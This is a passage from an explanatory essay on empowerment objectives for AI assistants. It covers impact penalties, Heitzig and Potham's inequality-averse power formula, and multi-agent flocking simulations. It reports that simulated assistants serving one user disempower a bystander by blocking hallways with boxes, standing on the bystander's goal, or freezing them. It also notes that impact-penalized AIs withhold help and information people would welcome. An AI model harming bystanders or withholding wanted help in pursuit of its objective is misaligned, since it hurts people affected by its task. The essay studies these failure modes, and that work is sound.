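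Since all five scores have limits, the total is never infinite, which removes the problems of unlimited empowerment and hopeless states. But the task score still has to represent what the person wants, and it has no consistent value for the woman with circular preferences. The AI could still determine that it should wait and tell the truth, but not which drink to propose.

### What people go without

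Most of these limits prevent some help that people would have welcomed. With the weights above, unlocking the garden for the man in the hallway loses 10.5 points for impact, and success at the task can add at most 2, so the robot would never propose it. Deference doesn't solve this, because in Nayebi's model the person can only approve or reject what the AI suggests.

Penalizing change most disadvantages people who are already badly off, since they need the largest changes. Nayebi considers a person who can't reach the off switch. An AI that leaves the switch out of reach receives no penalty, because nothing has changed. By the same formula, an AI that put a switch within the person's reach would receive the full penalty for the improvement.

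Withholding information has a similar effect. Jayamma, the brick carrier who accepted lower pay than the men, might want equal pay if an AI told her that other kilns offered it. An AI that was not allowed to change what she wanted would not tell her. Its silence would also help determine what she wanted, but no penalty would count that influence.

The designer chooses the extra goals, what counts as doing nothing, the weights and the deadline, and these choices can favour whoever benefits from present arrangements. Suppose the kiln's owner supplies the extra goals, and one is to keep the kiln's profits as they are. A raise for Jayamma then counts as a side effect for the AI to avoid. The designer has decided which preferences the AI may help to satisfy, without changing anyone's preferences.

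Letting people approve particular changes would reduce these drawbacks. The man could ask the robot to unlock the garden, and it would do so without a penalty. But this works only for people who know what to ask for. Jayamma didn't, and an AI that isn't allowed to raise the subject can't ask for her approval.

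## When empowering one person weakens another

A measure of one person's power doesn't determine what an AI should do when two people's power depends on the same thing. Suppose the kiln where Jayamma carries bricks has a locked gate. If she has the key, she decides whether she is at the kiln or at home, which gives her 1 bit of influence. If the owner has the only key, he has that bit and she has none. An AI that maximised the owner's empowerment would give him the key, provided its sensor registered where she was. An AI that maximised his attainment power would do the same, because he might want her at the kiln or might want her at home.

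Deleting every goal about other people would prevent this, but it would also delete kind ones. And people can lose power to each other even if nobody wants to control anyone, because they share corridors, cars and assistants. Heitzig and Potham say they haven't investigated how people influence one another's power.

### What happens to a bystander

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies an assistant that helps one person, the *user*, and has no instructions about a second person in the same space, the *bystander*. The paper introduces *Disempower-Grid*, a collection of small simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. Each simulated person plans a route to a goal and is rewarded for reaching it, whatever happens to the other, so the assistant can help one without hurting the other.

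To define disempowerment, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, with later steps counting for less:

J(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ E(sₜ)

Here π is the assistant's policy and E(sₜ) is the bystander's empowerment at step t. The assistant disempowers the bystander if J is lower under π than under a reference policy, which in the experiments is to move at random. E is the information that a person's next action carries about their position three steps later, when everybody otherwise moves at random. This is a rough estimate of empowerment, not a channel capacity.

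The first version, from November 2025, used four example grids and four objectives that don't require knowing the user's goal: an estimate of empowerment, the variance method from *AvE*, and two of Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures. In one grid, assistants trained on each of the four objectives used a box to block a hallway that the bystander needed.

The revised version has a new title, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, and a broader test. The researchers generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander:

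| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The difference between the objectives is statistically significant in the last two rows but not in the first two.

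The first version of the study presented disempowerment as a flaw in objectives that ignore people's goals. But in the revised version, the assistant trained on the user's success does at least as much damage as the one trained on the user's empowerment, and far more when it can freeze people. The problem is therefore mainly that the assistant serves one person, whether it pursues that person's goal or their empowerment. According to an appendix, the assistant trained on the user's success can see the user's goal, so it may be closer to an assistant that knows the goal than to one that has to guess.

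Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the 96%. An assistant focused on one goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant that maximises empowerment already assumes the bystander will move at random, so it gains less by stopping them. Yang and colleagues haven't tested this. They also think an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way, which would explain the fall from 56% to 31%.

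In one layout with severe disempowerment, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

The third case counts as disempowerment only because the reference policy is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident. Leaving the box alone therefore counts as a loss, though it wouldn't if the reference assistant did nothing. The rates in the table come from small, crowded grids where boxes can block the user in from the start, so they don't indicate how often a hospital robot would get in a patient's way.

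The revised version also includes a theorem that the bystander ends up with less empowerment if the assistant often takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, and the resulting harm exceeds any good the assistant does the bystander in other ways. This is nearly true by definition, so the evidence comes from the experiments.

### Counting both people

An obvious remedy is *joint empowerment*, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried it on 110 layouts that varied the positions of the goal and of a key that each person had to collect first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

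With this approach, the user's reward across the 106 layouts was significantly lower than with an assistant devoted to the user alone, and the bystander's was significantly higher (p < 0.001 for both). In one layout that the researchers show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that moved at random. So the user lost part of the benefit of having an assistant, which may be acceptable if it avoids shutting somebody else in. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility, and say that whether the loss is acceptable depends on whose interests the assistant should serve.

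The paper gives both people equal weight and points out that no fact determines the right weights. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a busy hospital. Maximizing a plain sum of empowerment can still sacrifice one person if someone else gains enough.

### A total that protects the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham replace the plain sum with a total that gives more weight to people with less power. They start with everyone's attainment power and require the following:

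- The total depends only on how much power people have, not on who they are, and it rises if anyone's power rises.
- Someone whose power is the same in two states doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
- Discounting everybody's chances of success equally doesn't change which states rank higher.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their order.
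- For one person alone, power in unrelated situations adds up.

They prove that only one formula meets all these requirements, apart from the choice of unit:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, I is each person's attainment power, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality.

Suppose a robot has one day to help two neighbours. Clara can't leave her flat without a ramp, so she can attain one goal, which is to stay in. David can drive to eight places, and could reach 64 if the robot repaired his car. With ξ = 1, the two ways of adding up their power disagree:

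| Robot's choice | Clara | David | Plain sum | Heitzig and Potham's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 | −0.17 |
| Build the ramp | 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 | 0.68 |
| Repair the car | 0 bits | 6 bits | 6 | −0.02 |

A robot that maximised the plain sum would repair the car. One that maximised Heitzig and Potham's total would build the ramp, even if the repair gave David a million destinations. The second robot would also repair the car if ξ were below about 0.41.

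Trades between better-off people are less one-sided. With ξ = 1, a robot can take one option from a person who has 20 if it gives at least two to another person who has 20, or at least five to a person who has 40. When power rises in proportion to some resource, such as money, the robot divides the resource equally. A plain sum of people's power would be the same whether the robot divided the resource equally or gave it all to one person.

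In 2025, Heitzig and Potham recommended ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two things. No gain to somebody else who already has such a choice can make up for losing it. But this holds for only one other person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and the robot can take one person's bit away while raising the other two to 3 bits. The total rises from −0.58 to −0.32, so the robot does it. The 2026 version contains the general rule, which is that the protection holds against the gains of k other people with 1 bit each if

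k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

ξ would have to be at least 13.3 to protect each resident of a town of 10,000 from the combined gains of all the others. As ξ grows, the robot comes closer to considering only the least powerful person. Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their requirements, especially the strong aversion to inequality, may seem extreme, but defend them on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

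The formula also has the awkward consequence that adding a person always lowers the total, because each person adds a positive term to the sum inside the logarithm. If Clara and David, with 1 and 3 bits, had a child with 2 bits, the total would fall from 0.68 to 0.19. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed set of people, and expect such questions about population to arise when the approach is applied on a very large scale.

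### Adding up over time

The robot also has to compare futures. Heitzig and Potham combine the totals at successive moments in a similar way:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ]

Here Pᵤ is the total at u steps from now, γ discounts later steps, and E averages over chance outcomes. A larger η (eta) makes the robot prefer steadier power over time, and a larger ρ (rho) makes it more averse to uncertainty. With η = ρ = 1, for example, the robot would rather give one person 1 bit for certain than an even chance of 0 or 2 bits.

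Suppose two people can either both have 1 bit now and 2 bits later, or take turns, with one having 1 bit and the other 2 bits at each time. With ξ = 1, no discounting and η = 2, the sum inside the logarithm is 1.25 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. A lower sum means a higher L, so the robot prefers the second future, in which the total number of bits is the same at both times.

This method adds up power across people at each moment, then over time, so the result doesn't show whether the same person is always at the bottom. Suppose two brothers inherit a farm that gives 3 bits of power to whoever runs it and none to the other. They could take turns running it for ten years each, or one could run it for all twenty. If the robot measures each brother's power only about a year ahead, the total is nearly the same at every moment under both plans, so the robot has almost no reason to prefer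 taking turns.

Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first computes each person's power over a lifetime and then combines these totals across people. With ξ = 2 and η = 1, this version clearly favors taking turns. They chose the opposite order mostly for practical reasons. Combining across people first gives the robot a score for the present moment, which suits standard training methods, and applied economists usually use the same order for questions that span generations.

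### One person with hopeless prospects

If somebody's attainment power is minus infinity, the term 2^(−ξI) is infinite, so the total for everyone is minus infinity. Suppose Clara and David have a neighbour, Eva, with no attainable goal, and the robot can't help her. The total is then minus infinity whether the robot builds the ramp, repairs the car or does nothing. A plain sum fails in the same way. Heitzig and Potham's rule that everyone always has at least one attained goal prevents this.

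Their 2025 version allowed negative values, and a very low value also causes trouble. Suppose chance alone decides which of 1,024 goals Eva attains. If ζ, the exponent in attainment power, is 2, she has −10 bits. With ξ = 1, she then adds 1,024 to the sum inside the logarithm. Raising her to −9 bits removes 512 from the sum, while building Clara's ramp removes 0.5. The robot would therefore choose to give Eva that one bit over building a thousand ramps, even though chance would still decide almost entirely which goals she attains.

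The small constant ε that Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 would also keep the total finite, but its value would determine how much a person with no attainable goals matters. Such a person adds 1,000 to the sum inside the logarithm if ε = 0.001, and 1,000,000 if ε = 0.000001.

People whom the robot can't affect still change its behaviour. The robot chooses at random, with higher-scoring choices more likely, and including these people shrinks the difference between the scores without changing which choice ranks higher. With β = 5, the value in the 2025 simulation, and η = ρ = 1, a robot deciding only between the ramp and the car would build the ramp 92% of the time. If the total also included 8,000 other people with 3 bits each, whom neither choice affected, it would build the ramp 50.05% of the time. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise β roughly in proportion to the population,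 which would remove much of the caution that random choice was meant to provide.

### Groups in which everyone seeks influence

In all these cases, a single AI decides how much power to give each person. In April 2026, Shah and colleagues examined what happens when many agents act at once, each on its own measure of empowerment. They treat an agent's own actions as a signal and everybody else's as noise. In the simplest case, with two agents, the first agent's empowerment is

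E₁ = ½ log₂ [1 + σ₁P₁ / (N + σ₂P₂)]

Here N is the noise in the first agent's sensor, P₁ and P₂ are the two agents' power limits, and σ₁ and σ₂ are how strongly each agent's actions affect that sensor. Suppose σ₁ = σ₂ = N = 1 and P₁ = 3. If the second agent does nothing, the first agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the second agent acts with P₂ = 2, that falls to half a bit, even if the second agent never meant to obstruct the first.

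An agent that can influence several things must divide its power among them, and the best division depends on what the other agents do. The algorithm gives each agent in turn its best division and repeats this until no agent can gain by changing only its own division, which is a *Nash equilibrium*. This measure treats everyone else's actions as noise, so it leaves out what agents could achieve by agreeing on a plan. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could also measure the power of groups, based on the goals their members could attain together.

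Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums with their tips joined by an elastic tendon. Each controlled the twisting force at its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When both maximised their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When they were about equally strong, both could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. If one instead maximised the other's empowerment, the other could get upright with much less force of its own.

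The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed, each tending to turn in the same direction as its neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, the flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell because no agent had much control over its own heading. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, average empowerment stayed much higher, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

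Finally, in a flock of 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the others, which lined up together and gave up their freedom to choose a direction. The followers had the same role as Yang and colleagues' assistant, but they also lost influence themselves.

These are simulations of simple physical systems, and the results depend on what the sensors register. Shah and colleagues note that in earlier work with a related objective, agents that tried to keep many different views open formed a cohesive, aligned flock. So maximising everyone's influence doesn't by itself lead a group towards or away from agreement.

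### Whether adding up power is a moral judgement

Empowerment was appealing because it let an AI help people without anyone deciding what was good for them. But when the AI serves several people, someone has to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. With ξ = 0.3, David gets his car repaired, and with ξ = 1, Clara gets her ramp. Neither the mathematics nor the facts about their lives can determine which value of ξ is right.

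Heitzig and Potham answer that other approaches face the same kind of problem. An AI that maximises welfare can also shift power from one person to another, and it has to decide who counts. A plain sum is no more neutral than their total, since it treats one bit for Clara and one bit for David as equally important. An assistant that serves only its user gives the bystander a weight of zero, which is also a judgement, though its designer may never notice making it.

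This is a good reply to anyone who thinks some other objective avoids the problem, but it also implies that measuring power instead of preferences doesn't avoid it. An explicit ξ at least lets people see one of the judgements and argue about it.

The list of goals is harder to argue about because it looks like a factual description of what people can do. If someone split Clara's goal of staying home into ten things she can do there, like the ten kinds of tea, her power would rise from 0 to 3.32 bits. The ramp would then raise it only to 3.46 bits, so the robot would repair David's car, with ξ still at 1.
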